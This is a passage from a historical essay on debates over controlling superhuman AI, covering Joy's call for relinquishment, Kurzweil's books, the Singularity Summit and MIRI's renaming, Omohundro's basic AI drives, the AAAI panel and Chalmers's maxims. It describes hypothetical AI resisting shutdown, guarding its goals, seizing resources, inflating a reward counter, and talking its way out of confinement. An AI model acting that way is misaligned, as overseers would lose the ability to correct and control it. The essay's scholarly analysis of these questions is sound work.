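The machines obey in both cases. In the first, they still end up in charge because people come to depend on them, and in the second, they serve only a few people. Most people would lose in either case, even if Good's condition held. By quoting the murderer Theodore Kaczynski, Kurzweil gave his readers a more searching argument about control than most authors of the time did.

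### Joy's essay

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had helped create the programming language Java. He met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, read part of the manuscript, and felt sure Kurzweil was understating the probability of a bad outcome. His essay was Wired's cover story for April 2000. Markoff (2000) called him an "unlikely prophet" when reporting on the essay that March.

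Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. These technologies also depend on knowledge more than on rare materials or large factories, so a small group or even one person might cause a catastrophe. He did not think people could escape it by moving into space, since most of them would have to stay behind. He also distrusted shields, and objected that the kind of immune system Drexler had proposed for the biosphere might attack the biosphere itself.

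Joy concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Self-replication is not a very good guide to the danger from AI, however, because a single superintelligence could do terrible harm without copying itself, and a million docile ones might do none. Joy's argument from his own work is more relevant. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, with limited success, and had found that people overestimate their ability to design things. He thought it more than likely that a robotic future would not turn out as well as its supporters imagined. Bostrom had assumed in 1998 that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, but someone with Joy's experience would expect such mistakes.

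Joy also rejected the idea of merging. If we download ourselves into our technology, he asked, what are the chances that we will still be ourselves, or even human? He thought the robots "would in no sense be our children", which contradicts Moravec as well as Kurzweil, but he didn't argue for this judgement. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, disagreed just as simply, telling him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

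Joy's main example of successful relinquishment was biological weapons. The United States had unconditionally given up developing them, and a convention against them followed in 1972. This is a good example of a country deciding that it was safer without a weapon that others could easily copy. It is much weaker evidence that treaties work, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a secret programme anyway.

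Joy admitted that the newer technologies would be harder to police because companies were developing them for profit and because the technologies' civilian and military uses were hard to separate. He thought inspection would have to be on "an unprecedented scale", with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

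### Kurzweil's first answer

Kurzweil replied in October 2000. He did not dispute the dangers, and remarked that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. He disputed the remedy, for four reasons:

- It would abandon people with cancer and other diseases that the same research might cure.
- Any company or country that stopped would be committing "economic suicide".
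- Nanotechnology is the result of miniaturization in many separate projects, so there is no single programme to close.
- A ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it.

Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up only particular dangerous steps. For example, they could agree not to build machines that can replicate in the natural environment, or they could use what the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called a broadcast architecture, in which a machine cannot copy itself without instructions from a secure central computer. Kurzweil was also encouraged that computer viruses had done less harm than people feared because defences had improved along with them.

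Near the start of his reply, Kurzweil asked who could be sure that robots more intelligent than us would "remain reliably friendly to mere humans". This is very close to Good's condition. But he never came back to the question, and all his proposals were about pathogens and tiny replicating machines.

Max More also answered Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had already thought deeply about these matters.

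Joy and Kurzweil turned out to disagree less than their reputations suggested. According to Kurzweil, Joy told him by email that he had never meant to propose a broad ban. Joy's examples of narrower restrictions were a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology and an agreement not to publish the genetic sequences of pathogens. Kurzweil accepted both, with exceptions to the first, and in October 2005 they co-wrote a newspaper article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

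Neither of Joy's examples concerns AI. He said where biologists and nanotechnologists should stop, but not where AI researchers should. Kurzweil had named no safeguard for AI. The most famous public argument of the period about dangerous technology therefore added almost nothing about how to control superintelligence.

### The chapter on promise and peril, 2005

*The Singularity Is Near* has a serious chapter on danger, which takes up 36 of nearly 500 pages, according to the contents list Kurzweil published. In it, Kurzweil calculated how quickly nanobots, robots about the size of molecules, could consume all life on Earth if they replicated out of control. Living things contain about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and a nanobot might need 10⁶, so consuming all life would produce about 10³⁹ nanobots. One nanobot could reach that number by doubling about 130 times. At 100 seconds per doubling, this would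 take about three and a half hours, though he thought the nanobots would need weeks to spread around the globe.

He then described a worse case, in which an attacker lets the nanobots spread thinly and unnoticed for some weeks before making them multiply everywhere at once. That would leave about 90 minutes to respond.

In Kurzweil's defences, each new technology protects against the dangers of the one before. Nanobots would protect people from engineered viruses, and strong AI, his term for AI at human levels and beyond, would protect them from nanobots. But unfriendly AI would then be "an even more compelling existential risk", and he offers no later technology to protect against it.

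| Danger | Kurzweil's defences | What he conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered viruses | Antiviral drugs, a global watch for new pathogens, faster approval of medicines, and later nanobots | The existing smallpox vaccine would not stop a modified virus |
| Self-replicating nanobots | Limits on replication, a nanobot immune system, and later strong AI | A determined attacker could get past each layer of protection |
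| Strong AI | Open markets, and encouraging liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge | There is "no absolute protection", and the strategy is vague |

Kurzweil discussed protection from strong AI in three short passages totaling about 550 words. He wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", so the methods that might contain nanobots would fail against it. He said that no purely technical strategy could work, because a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. He recommended fostering good values in society so that the AI growing out of it would share them, and added, "If this sounds vague, it is."

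The chapter ends with an imaginary conversation in which Kurzweil says strong AI will help people keep ahead of hostile nanotechnology. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, replies, "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil answers, "Indeed." In the first chapter he had cut the condition from Good's sentence, but here he has Ludd state a similar one and agrees that this defense depends on it.

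Kurzweil's claim that no technical strategy can work is too strong. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* that it does not hold if the strategy concerns how people design the greater intelligence. Like Vinge's case against confinement, Kurzweil's claim assumes that the machine wants to defeat its makers. Nobody in 2005 knew how to reliably give a machine aims that people share, but that does not make the problem insoluble.

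Hibbard also wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate other dangerous technologies. He pointed out that Kurzweil opposed secretive government programmes for AI but preferred them for viruses in his article with Joy.

Kurzweil's case against relinquishment is also weaker for AI than for the other technologies. By 2005 his main argument was that responsible researchers need dangerous knowledge to build defences. That makes sense for viruses, since nobody can make a vaccine without studying the disease. But he believed there was no reliable defence against strong AI, and if so, pressing ahead creates the danger without the protection. He could reply that a friendly AI would defend against an unfriendly one. That may be true, but somebody would first have to know how to build a friendly one.

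Kurzweil also argued that only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop technology altogether. That is plausible, but limiting one kind of AI would be a much smaller step. He accepted narrow limits elsewhere. He praised the ten-month pause in gene-splicing research in the 1970s, which gave biologists time to agree on safety rules, and said that similar pauses "may be needed from time to time". He thought pauses would probably be unnecessary for nanotechnology and did not say whether AI might need one.

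### *The Singularity Is Nearer*, 2024

The seventh of the eight chapters in Kurzweil's most recent book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), is called "Peril". David Honigmann, reviewing the book for The Spectator, says the chapter covers nuclear war, new biochemical threats, nanotechnology and rogue AI.

Kurzweil (2024) adapted part of the book for Time as *The Promise and Peril of AI*. He wrote that people should concentrate on making AI systems "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing". He praised principles that researchers agreed on at a 2017 conference he attended, including that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. He also saw promise in "eliciting latent knowledge", a research project on getting an AI to report all the relevant information it has, not just what people seem to want to hear.

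He also warned that people will not be able to understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, even if it explains them. He wrote that countries will have strong reasons to race to build one, and may neglect safety if they do. He found some encouragement in recent laws and international declarations, and called himself cautiously optimistic.

Kurzweil still offered merging as a reason for hope, though he now said that AI will be us "in an important sense". He also raised a problem with merging, asking where the human decision-making will be if most of a person's thinking takes place in a machine.

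### Does merging settle whose aims prevail?

Merging with machines would not settle the question of control if the machine part did most of the thinking, as Kurzweil describes. It would settle the question if the machine part only added memory and speed, and served the aims people already had. But Kurzweil held that a greater intelligence always gets around the measures of a lesser one. If so, the biological part of a merged mind should also be unable to control the far more intelligent machine part. He can avoid this conclusion by assuming that the machine part shares the person's aims from the start, but his argument was meant to establish that.

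The word "us" is also ambiguous in the argument. Kurzweil counted any nonbiological intelligence that derives from human civilization as human. By that definition, an AI that killed everybody would still be us, so the claim that AI will be us doesn't reassure anyone who hopes to survive. The claim is reassuring only if "us" means the people now living, or at least minds that continue theirs, and then it is a prediction that could be false. Moravec's phrase "our culture" had the same ambiguity.

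People would still have different aims even after a successful merger with machines. Kurzweil acknowledged an apparent "lack of consensus" about what human values are. A tyrant who merged with a machine would be more capable. People who did not merge would struggle to object, since Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2099 those without implants would be unable to have meaningful conversations with those who had them.

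Merging with machines would also create new problems of control. In 2005 Kurzweil asked who would control the nanobots in people's bodies. He mentioned that hackers might gain access to them and that governments would sometimes legitimately need to monitor the software running in someone's brain. A person whose thoughts run on hardware that others can access has given up a kind of control that everyone now has.

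### What if unmerged machines come first?

In Kurzweil's own timetables, separate machines come before the merger. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he expected that by 2029 a $1,000 computer would have the capacity of about a thousand human brains, while neural implants would only be becoming available. The clear distinction between people and computers is not gone until the chapter on 2099, so people would live alongside separate machines at least as capable as themselves for up to seventy years.

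The gap is much shorter in the 2024 book, but it remains. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes Kurzweil as predicting that people will build the brain interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". So a superhuman machine that has not merged with anyone would help design the devices that connect people to machines, and people would have to trust its designs before putting those devices inside their heads.

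Merging with machines cannot replace Good's condition that the machine be docile, because that condition has to hold before anyone can merge safely. If the machine is docile enough to give honest help, merging may go as Kurzweil hopes. Otherwise, the merger might never happen, or the machine might control how it happens.

Kurzweil's other safeguard could help during that period. He thought that AI would develop in small steps, each subject to "market acceptance", so products that served people badly would fail. This is a reasonable expectation where buyers can see what is wrong, as they can with an assistant that books the wrong flights. It is much less reliable in three kinds of case:

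- The harm falls on people other than the buyer. The customer for an autonomous weapon is not the person it is aimed at.
- The fault appears only after the machine has become powerful. Kurzweil repeated Yudkowsky's warning that people must get a self-improving AI right the first time, and a market learns from failures.
- The machine tells people what they want to hear. Buyers would then reward it for seeming good, and Kurzweil himself described this in 2024 as a growing risk.

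### Which treatment fits each book

| Book | Room for danger from AI | Main remedy | Treatment of Good's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) | None in its discussion of machines that rival people | Time to adjust | Leaves it out |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | A short exchange and the Kaczynski passage | Merging | Argues that it need not be met |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | About 550 words on protection, in a 36-page chapter on danger | Merging, markets and good values | Argues that no technical method can meet it, but assumes that AI will share human values |
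| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | Part of a chapter on peril | Alignment research, regulation and better institutions, with merging in support | Keeps it as work to be done |

The 1999 entry is debatable, because Kurzweil also told readers that the human race was at risk. Joy reported that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for nearly even odds of disaster. The 2005 book is harder to place because it combines two conflicting treatments.

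Strictly speaking, only Kurzweil's 1990 book drops the controllability caveat, and he wrote more about danger in each of the next two. But the longest of these discussions gave readers little reason to work on controlling AI, because he argued that technical methods were bound to fail and that the machines would be us anyway. By 2024 he was recommending a technical research project on making AI systems honest.

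## The Singularity Summit, Singularity University and the renaming of the institute

Ray Kurzweil planned to hand out signed advance copies of *The Singularity Is Near* at a Stanford conference in September 2005. For the next seven years, optimists like him and writers focused on control, like Yudkowsky, spoke at the same events, and both called their subject the Singularity. This ended in the winter of 2012–13, when the Singularity Institute sold its conference and gave up its name.

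### Accelerating Change, 2003 to 2005

The futurist John Smart's Acceleration Studies Foundation held three annual conferences called Accelerating Change, all at Stanford. In *Accelerating Change Conference*, gui noir, a reader of the technology site Slashdot, repeated the claim that the first of these would be the world's first conference to focus on "the consequences of a technological singularity". The organisers thought acceleration might be a basic feature of any complex system, such as computers or ecosystems, according to the press release in Nanotechnology Now's *Accelerating Change* (2003). On that view, as in Kurzweil's books, the Singularity is part of a general trend that no single machine starts.

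The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004) includes a question about the major "benefits and risks" of accelerating change among the conference's key questions. The list of topics for the 42 speakers includes outsourcing, video on demand, micropayments and network security, but nothing on controlling intelligent machines.

The 2005 conference came closer, because its theme was artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification. KurzweilAI's *Accelerating Change 2005 focuses on AI and IA* (2005) announced a keynote by Kurzweil and another by Vinge on strategies for avoiding a "hard takeoff". The foundation then put the series on hiatus. Kurzweil and Smart spoke at the first Singularity Summit in May 2006.

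### The first Summit, 2006

The Singularity Institute started the Summit with Kurzweil and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. The first Summit was a free one-day event at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Its sponsors included the institute, Thiel's hedge fund and Kurzweil's website.

In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the Extropians the press release, which defines the Singularity in two ways. The organisers called it a "hypothesized creation of superintelligence". Kurzweil, quoted in the next paragraph, called it a period of extremely rapid technological change, and nobody pointed out that the two definitions differ.

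The release also lists a question for most of the speakers. Kurzweil's question was whether the Singularity would come gradually or suddenly, and "how will humans stay in control?" The second part is close to Good's condition, which Kurzweil had cut from his quotation of Good the year before. Yudkowsky's question was how people could shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. Bostrom's talk was titled "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks", but his question was whether superintelligence would help people reduce *other* risks, such as war fought with nanotechnology.

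The novelist Cory Doctorow's question, "Will our technology serve us, or control us?", was about copyright, though it sounds like another one about superintelligence. He gave its subtitle in Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006) as "How the copyright wars threaten technological progress".

Three days before the summit, Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that no speaker seemed likely to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. The writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies, while Yudkowsky was very clear about the dangers but, in Hibbard's view, just as clear about his contempt for regulation. Hibbard suggested inviting James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, who spoke the next year.

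### How many talks were about control?

MIRI's Summit archive lists the talks for all seven years. The table leaves out introductions, panels, debates, interviews and one follow-up by Kurzweil. A title counts if it clearly refers to large-scale risk or to the control or friendliness of machines.

| Year | Talks | Titles on risk or control | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11 | 1 | Bostrom |
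| 2007 | 19 | 3 | J. Storrs Hall, Charles Harper, Yudkowsky |
| 2008 | 13 | 0 | |
| 2009 | 26 | 2 | Anna Salamon, Yudkowsky |
| 2010 | 20 | 1 | David Hanson |
| 2011 | 23 | 1 | Yudkowsky |
| 2012 | 15 | 1 | Muehlhauser |
| Total | 127 | 9 | |

That is about 7%. A looser reading would add roughly eight more, such as Ben Goertzel's "Pathways to beneficial artificial general intelligence". The archive is slightly incomplete, since it lacks a 2009 talk on DNA that the blogger Razib Khan described.

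The talks' titles understate how much the speakers said about danger, at least in the early years. Judging by the announced questions as well as the titles, five of the eleven talks in 2006 addressed danger: those by Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked how likely it was that "superminds" would eclipse people. McKibben's talk, "Being good enough", might well be a sixth.

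The count for 2007 also rises to five out of nineteen. One addition is Hughes (2007), who wrote in the abstract of his talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, that people needed to take steps to keep machine minds from threatening everyone else. The other is the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whose talk was titled "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence". Bailey (2007) reports in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that Omohundro argued such machines would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, which could make them dangerous competitors.

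### What speakers proposed in 2007

The second Summit drew about 600 people to San Francisco. Emerson (2007), the institute's executive director, announced in the press release *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that speakers would address the "promise and peril" of advanced AI. He wrote that only a small group of scientists knew about the central issues, and that he had created the Summit to widen the discussion.

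Several speakers offered remedies, which Bailey reported for the magazine *Reason*. Hall argued against fixed moral rules, partly because a clever machine with access to its own source code could change them. He wanted designers to give machines something like a conscience, which can apply old principles to new cases. But such a machine could rewrite its conscience too, so Hall needed a reason why it would not do so, and the same reason might also protect fixed rules.

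Hall also wanted the source code to be public. He credited Robin Hanson with observing that people already live with corporations, which are "superhuman psychopaths", and suggested that people survive this partly because outsiders can audit the books. Auditing an AI's code would help only if the inspectors could understand it. Vinge had said in 1993 that the makers of a superhuman mind would not understand it, and outside inspectors probably wouldn't either.

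Hughes suggested that governments might keep dangerous AI to themselves, as they do nuclear weapons. Bailey objected that governments can be dangerous too, and that somebody would build AI in secret anyway. He concluded that everyone should hope the institute would succeed in creating a friendly AI first. So at least one reporter left the Summit with the institute's message, though most of the talks were about something else.

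Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, was more optimistic. He predicted that AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years, and said it would lower costs, end poverty in developing countries and help people make better moral choices. Bailey wondered whether anyone could really ignore the moral "suggestions" of such a clever assistant, which is a question about control even when the machine is helpful.

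### Three meanings of one word

In one of his two talks that year, Yudkowsky separated three ideas that people called the Singularity. He set them out in a short essay (Yudkowsky, 2007), giving each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, Smart |
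| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future much stranger | Nobody can predict what such minds will do | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Better minds can design still better minds | The process runs away, quickly producing superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

For the third strong claim, Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement must lead on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. The claim depends on that average, which nobody had measured. If it is 0.9, a single improvement leads to a total of only ten, including itself, before the process dies out, whereas if it is 1.1, the hundredth round of further improvements contains nearly 14,000.

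Yudkowsky thought that the core claims supported one another but that the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, a forecast for 2099 that extends today's trend in computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the intelligence explosion, in which progress speeds up once fast machines do the research. He found it "very annoying" when people mashed the three into "Singularity paste", because they could no longer see which claims their conclusions depended on.

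He described a second kind of harm, in which people read a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity and came away with none of the three ideas, only the impression that "crazy nerds" expected some huge event. They then dismissed it as a "geek religion".

The essay does not mention control, but its distinction between the three ideas matters for Good's condition, which has an obvious place only in the intelligence explosion. Accelerating change involves no first machine that could be docile, and an absolute event horizon would make precautions pointless, as Bostrom had argued in 1998. Someone who mixes the three can combine Good's self-improving machine with confidence drawn from Kurzweil's curves and overlook Good's condition.

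### The Summit broadens, 2008 to 2012

The institute's own conference covered more than the intelligence explosion. In 2008 the speakers discussed personal genomics, social robots and Intel's chips, and no talk's title was about risk or control. The closest was Marshall Brain's talk on robots and unemployment, but robots could cause unemployment even if people fully controlled them.

The publicity also changed. The 2007 release had advertised a discussion of the promise and peril of AI. *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, the announcement McCabe (2009) posted to a mailing list, described a conference about "increasing intelligence and accelerating change". In 2010 the audience could hear about mice that regenerate tissue, the future of energy, and intelligence in animals.

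Still, the institute gave the danger a prominent place in 2009. Anna Salamon, a member of its staff, gave the first talk after a short introduction. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported her argument that people and AI with different goals could end up competing for resources, and that people would lose. She said that making sure the goals matched would take even more care than handling nuclear weapons. Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, found the talk "not too surprising" because he already knew the institute's work, and thought she had rushed the end.

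Five talks from 2009 to 2012 had titles about risk or control. The institute's staff gave four of them, and the roboticist David Hanson gave the other, on why characters are the key to friendly AI. By then the subject's place on the programme depended almost entirely on the organisers.

### Singularity University

Kurzweil, Peter Diamandis and others had meanwhile founded a second institution with the word in its name, Singularity University, on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. They announced it the following February. Diamandis, a promoter of private space flight, had the idea while reading *The Singularity Is Near*, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*.

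Singularity University rented space from NASA and offered a nine-week graduate programme and three- and ten-day courses for executives. Its stated purpose was to prepare leaders to use fast-improving technologies against "humanity's grand challenges". In Huffington Post's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), Diamandis named Google and the investment firm ePlanet Ventures as corporate founders. Google gave $1.5 million a year for a time, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. NASA's support was more limited than the first reports suggested. NASA (2009) first called the Ames director, Pete Worden, one of the founders, but later clarified that he had only hosted the founding meeting and given advice.

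NASA's announcement lists ten fields of study, including one on AI and robotics and another on "policy, law and ethics", so the curriculum had room for the question of control. But the announcement mentions no danger from AI, and quotes Kurzweil looking forward to leaders who would create a "uniquely creative and productive future world". The news report *The Singularity University is launched with backing from NASA and Google* (2009) described the school as preparing scientists for a time when machines are smarter than people, and noted that Kurzweil had warned of the need to prepare for self-improving computers.

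Singularity University answers "It's complicated" when people ask how it relates to the Singularity that Kurzweil talks about. It explains that his book inspired the name but that it uses the word with a different focus. The university mostly taught about accelerating change, the first of Yudkowsky's three meanings of the word and the one in which control comes up least.

### The sale

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit, the Singularity Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute agreed to change its name and to help produce some later Summits. A few weeks earlier, the university had bought Singularity Hub, a popular website about new technology.

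The two organisations explained the sale differently. The university wanted an expanded conference built around its own teaching, with tracks on AI and robotics, energy, biotechnology, medicine, networks, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design. The list omitted "Policy, law and ethics", one of the ten fields in 2009. The university's chief executive, Rob Nail, said he was proud to support "ongoing serious research on the implications of AI" and that the institute was well respected for it. He evidently thought this research was worthwhile but saw it as the institute's job.

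The institute wanted to do more research. Muehlhauser, by then executive director, told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it had largely concentrated on building a movement for 12 years. He wrote that this had produced enough supporters and potential researchers to declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", so the sale of the word "Singularity" helped to pay for work on control. Neither announcement gives the price.

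In the university's press release, Muehlhauser also said that the meaning of "singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, when the institute was founded to study self-improving AI. He did not say who had broadened it, but Kurzweil's books certainly had, and so had the institute's own Summit.

### The new name

The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed by contract to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. It based its choice of new name on market research. Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that an organisation's activities change over time. MIRI cited the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study as examples of suitably general names. It also thought the new name reflected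 its growing emphasis on technical research, and said its mission remained the same.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that MIRI gave up the old name because "Singularity" had come to sound too optimistic. The new name does not refer to danger, safety or friendliness. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) repeated the assurance that the name's failure to describe the work was "a feature, not a bug", so some supporters may have worried about it.

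A LessWrong reader commenting on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* welcomed the change, saying that the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers odd associations. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes a period starting in 2013 in which AI safety became more mainstream and separated from transhumanism, and lists the sale and the renaming among its events.

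### Who was left using the word

The control-focused organisation that had done most to publicise the word "Singularity" therefore dropped it from its name, and an optimistic one took over its conference, brand and website. Later writing about "the Singularity" probably came from fewer people who cared about Good's condition. The Summit's programmes support this, because the institute's staff gave most of the later talks on the subject and the university had no obvious replacements.

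The university's own publications support a weaker version of the inference. Its launch announcement left out the danger from AI in 2009, nearly four years before the sale, so the sale did not cause the omission, and the university had not clearly committed to the condition beforehand. Press releases are also meant to attract students and sponsors, so they are a poor guide to what teachers said in class. The loss of "policy, law and ethics" between the two lists is suggestive, but the first list describes a curriculum and the second a conference.

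Kurzweil, the university's chancellor at the time of the sale, is the clearest counterexample. He was the most prominent optimist to keep the word "singularity", and he still took up the question of control. The word is in the title of his 2024 book, and by then he was recommending alignment research, which he had not done in 2005.

The sale probably made more difference to newcomers than to established authors. Until early 2013, newcomers who visited singularity.org found the website of an institute that considered advanced AI a threat to human survival. After that, the address belonged to a school that taught executives how to use new technology.

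## Academic work on control from 2008 to 2014, and later optimist essays

While talks about danger were becoming rare at the Singularity Summit, control was becoming an academic subject. Between 2008 and 2014, a computer scientist, a panel of AI researchers and two philosophers wrote about it for professional audiences. The computer scientist and the philosophers replaced Good's question about docility with the questions of what goals the machine would have and what it would do to achieve them.

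### Omohundro's chess robot

Vinge assumed in 1993 that a confined superhuman mind would want to escape, but he did not explain why. Stephen Omohundro, who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, offered an explanation. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals will behave in harmful ways unless people design them carefully. Omohundro presented a ten-minute version in Memphis in March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence.

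His example in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He assumed that the robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, and that it is powerful enough to reason about itself and the world beyond the board. It then has reasons to do several things that nobody asked for:

- Stop people from switching it off, because a robot that is off plays no chess.
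- Protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal would play less chess.
- Improve its own software, because it would play better from then on.
- Acquire more space, energy and matter, because these would help it, whoever they belong to.

The result, he said, would behave like a "sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

This argument does not depend on malice or a survival instinct. Nor does it depend on competition between machines, which Moravec and Vinge had relied on, so an agreement to stop racing would not remove the danger. It also suggests that people should not expect docility by default, because a machine with some other goal has a reason to resist control and to give bad advice if anyone asks how to control it.

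Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". Designers could therefore counteract them, but he doubted the obvious methods. A robot kept away from its own code would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If designers gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it might build a second machine to do the forbidden computing. He thought it hopeless to prevent such systems from improving themselves, and wanted people to make sure the systems had good goals when they did.

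That requires care as well. Suppose the robot has an internal counter of games won, and its designers tell it to make the counter as high as possible. It can then raise the number without playing. Omohundro compared this to rats that press a lever to stimulate their own brains and refuse food. His remedy was to define the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, which is easy for chess and much harder for human welfare.

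Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), published on a Utrecht University website, took Omohundro to mean that people should fear even simple chess algorithms. But he limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems and did not apply it to all goal-seeking programs. An ordinary chess program searches through moves and does not represent its own off switch, so it would not act to protect it. Omohundro did not show how powerful a system must be to behave this way, or whether people would build machines that pursue one goal so single-mindedly.

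Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following the logic. Omohundro had expected audiences to agree that there was a problem and start working on safe designs, but some people stood up at his lectures, red in the face, and shouted at him.

### The AAAI panel

AI researchers as a group were calmer, but mostly unconvinced. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and asked it to consider how far public anxieties were justified, and whether policies should constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems.

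The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of gene-splicing in 1975. The co-chairs chose the place partly for that association, but *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) stressed that the two situations differed. The biologists had faced sudden advances and had just paused their research, while AI researchers often found progress rather disappointing.

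One of the panel's three groups dealt with the pace of progress and with control. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and a large-scale loss of control. They grouped Kurzweil's hopes with films about rebellious robots as radical views that frightened the public. The group suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report gives little explanation for that comfort beyond the remarks about slow progress.

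The panel doubted Good's promise of an ultraintelligent machine, so it had no need to ask whether the machine would be docile and can't fairly be said to have dropped his condition. Still, Good had argued in 1970 that even a small chance of such a machine was worth discussing early, given the stakes. The panel's group concluded nearly the opposite and wanted attention to return to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

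The panellists nevertheless agreed on the value of more research into understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on its likelihood and risks. The sceptics therefore recommended some of the same research that worried people would have wanted, but mainly to prevent surprises from more ordinary systems.

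Bart Selman, a co-chair of the panel, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". Five years after the panel, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception finally starting to work, more than to any new argument about control. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the long-running project of that name back to the panel.

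### Chalmers on constraining machines

David Chalmers thought that philosophers and AI researchers had been wrong to ignore the Singularity. An invitation to the 2009 Summit led him to write about it. An academic journal published his paper in 2010, and later published 26 responses along with his reply. Chalmers left out Good's condition about control when he quoted Good, but he devoted two sections to how people might meet it.

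Chalmers distinguished internal constraints on a machine's abilities and values from external constraints on its contact with people. He considered building machines that only answer questions and have no goals of their own. He thought this might be a useful first step, but that somebody would eventually build autonomous machines, so their values would matter most.

A machine can be disastrous without being hostile. If it values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, he wrote, people cannot expect to survive in the long run. But a machine that values fulfilling human wishes might do so by changing what people wish for. Designers' influence over a machine's values also depends on how they make it. They can write goals directly into some systems, whereas a system that learns or evolves gets its values indirectly, through the behaviour its designers reward or select.

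As an external constraint, Chalmers imagined a "leakproof" Singularity, in which the machines run in a simulated world and people watch from outside. He concluded that this ideal is impossible or pointless, because a machine that nobody can observe is useless and one that people observe can influence them. A superintelligence with access to human texts could also learn enough psychology to get itself released. He thought the method might still work for a while with less capable machines.

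His advice comes in a footnote, as seven maxims. In plainer words, they are:

1. If possible, start with AI based on human brains, because it will probably inherit human values.
2. If not, give the AI values that are friendly to humans.
3. Make the first AIs averse to creating successors.
4. Go slowly.
5. Build AI inside virtual worlds.
6. Give it no way out of them.
7. Let in as little information about people as possible.

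The third maxim is the most original. An AI that dislikes creating successors would give people time to study each generation before they allowed the next. This would fill a gap in Good's condition, which covers only the first machine. Developers have since ignored the seventh maxim almost completely by training today's language models on enormous collections of human writing.

Chalmers saw that competition would work against all such constraints. When he discussed this at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. He set these practical questions aside, so his paper offers a fairly full list of measures designers could try but little reason to expect that they will.

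### Bostrom in 2003

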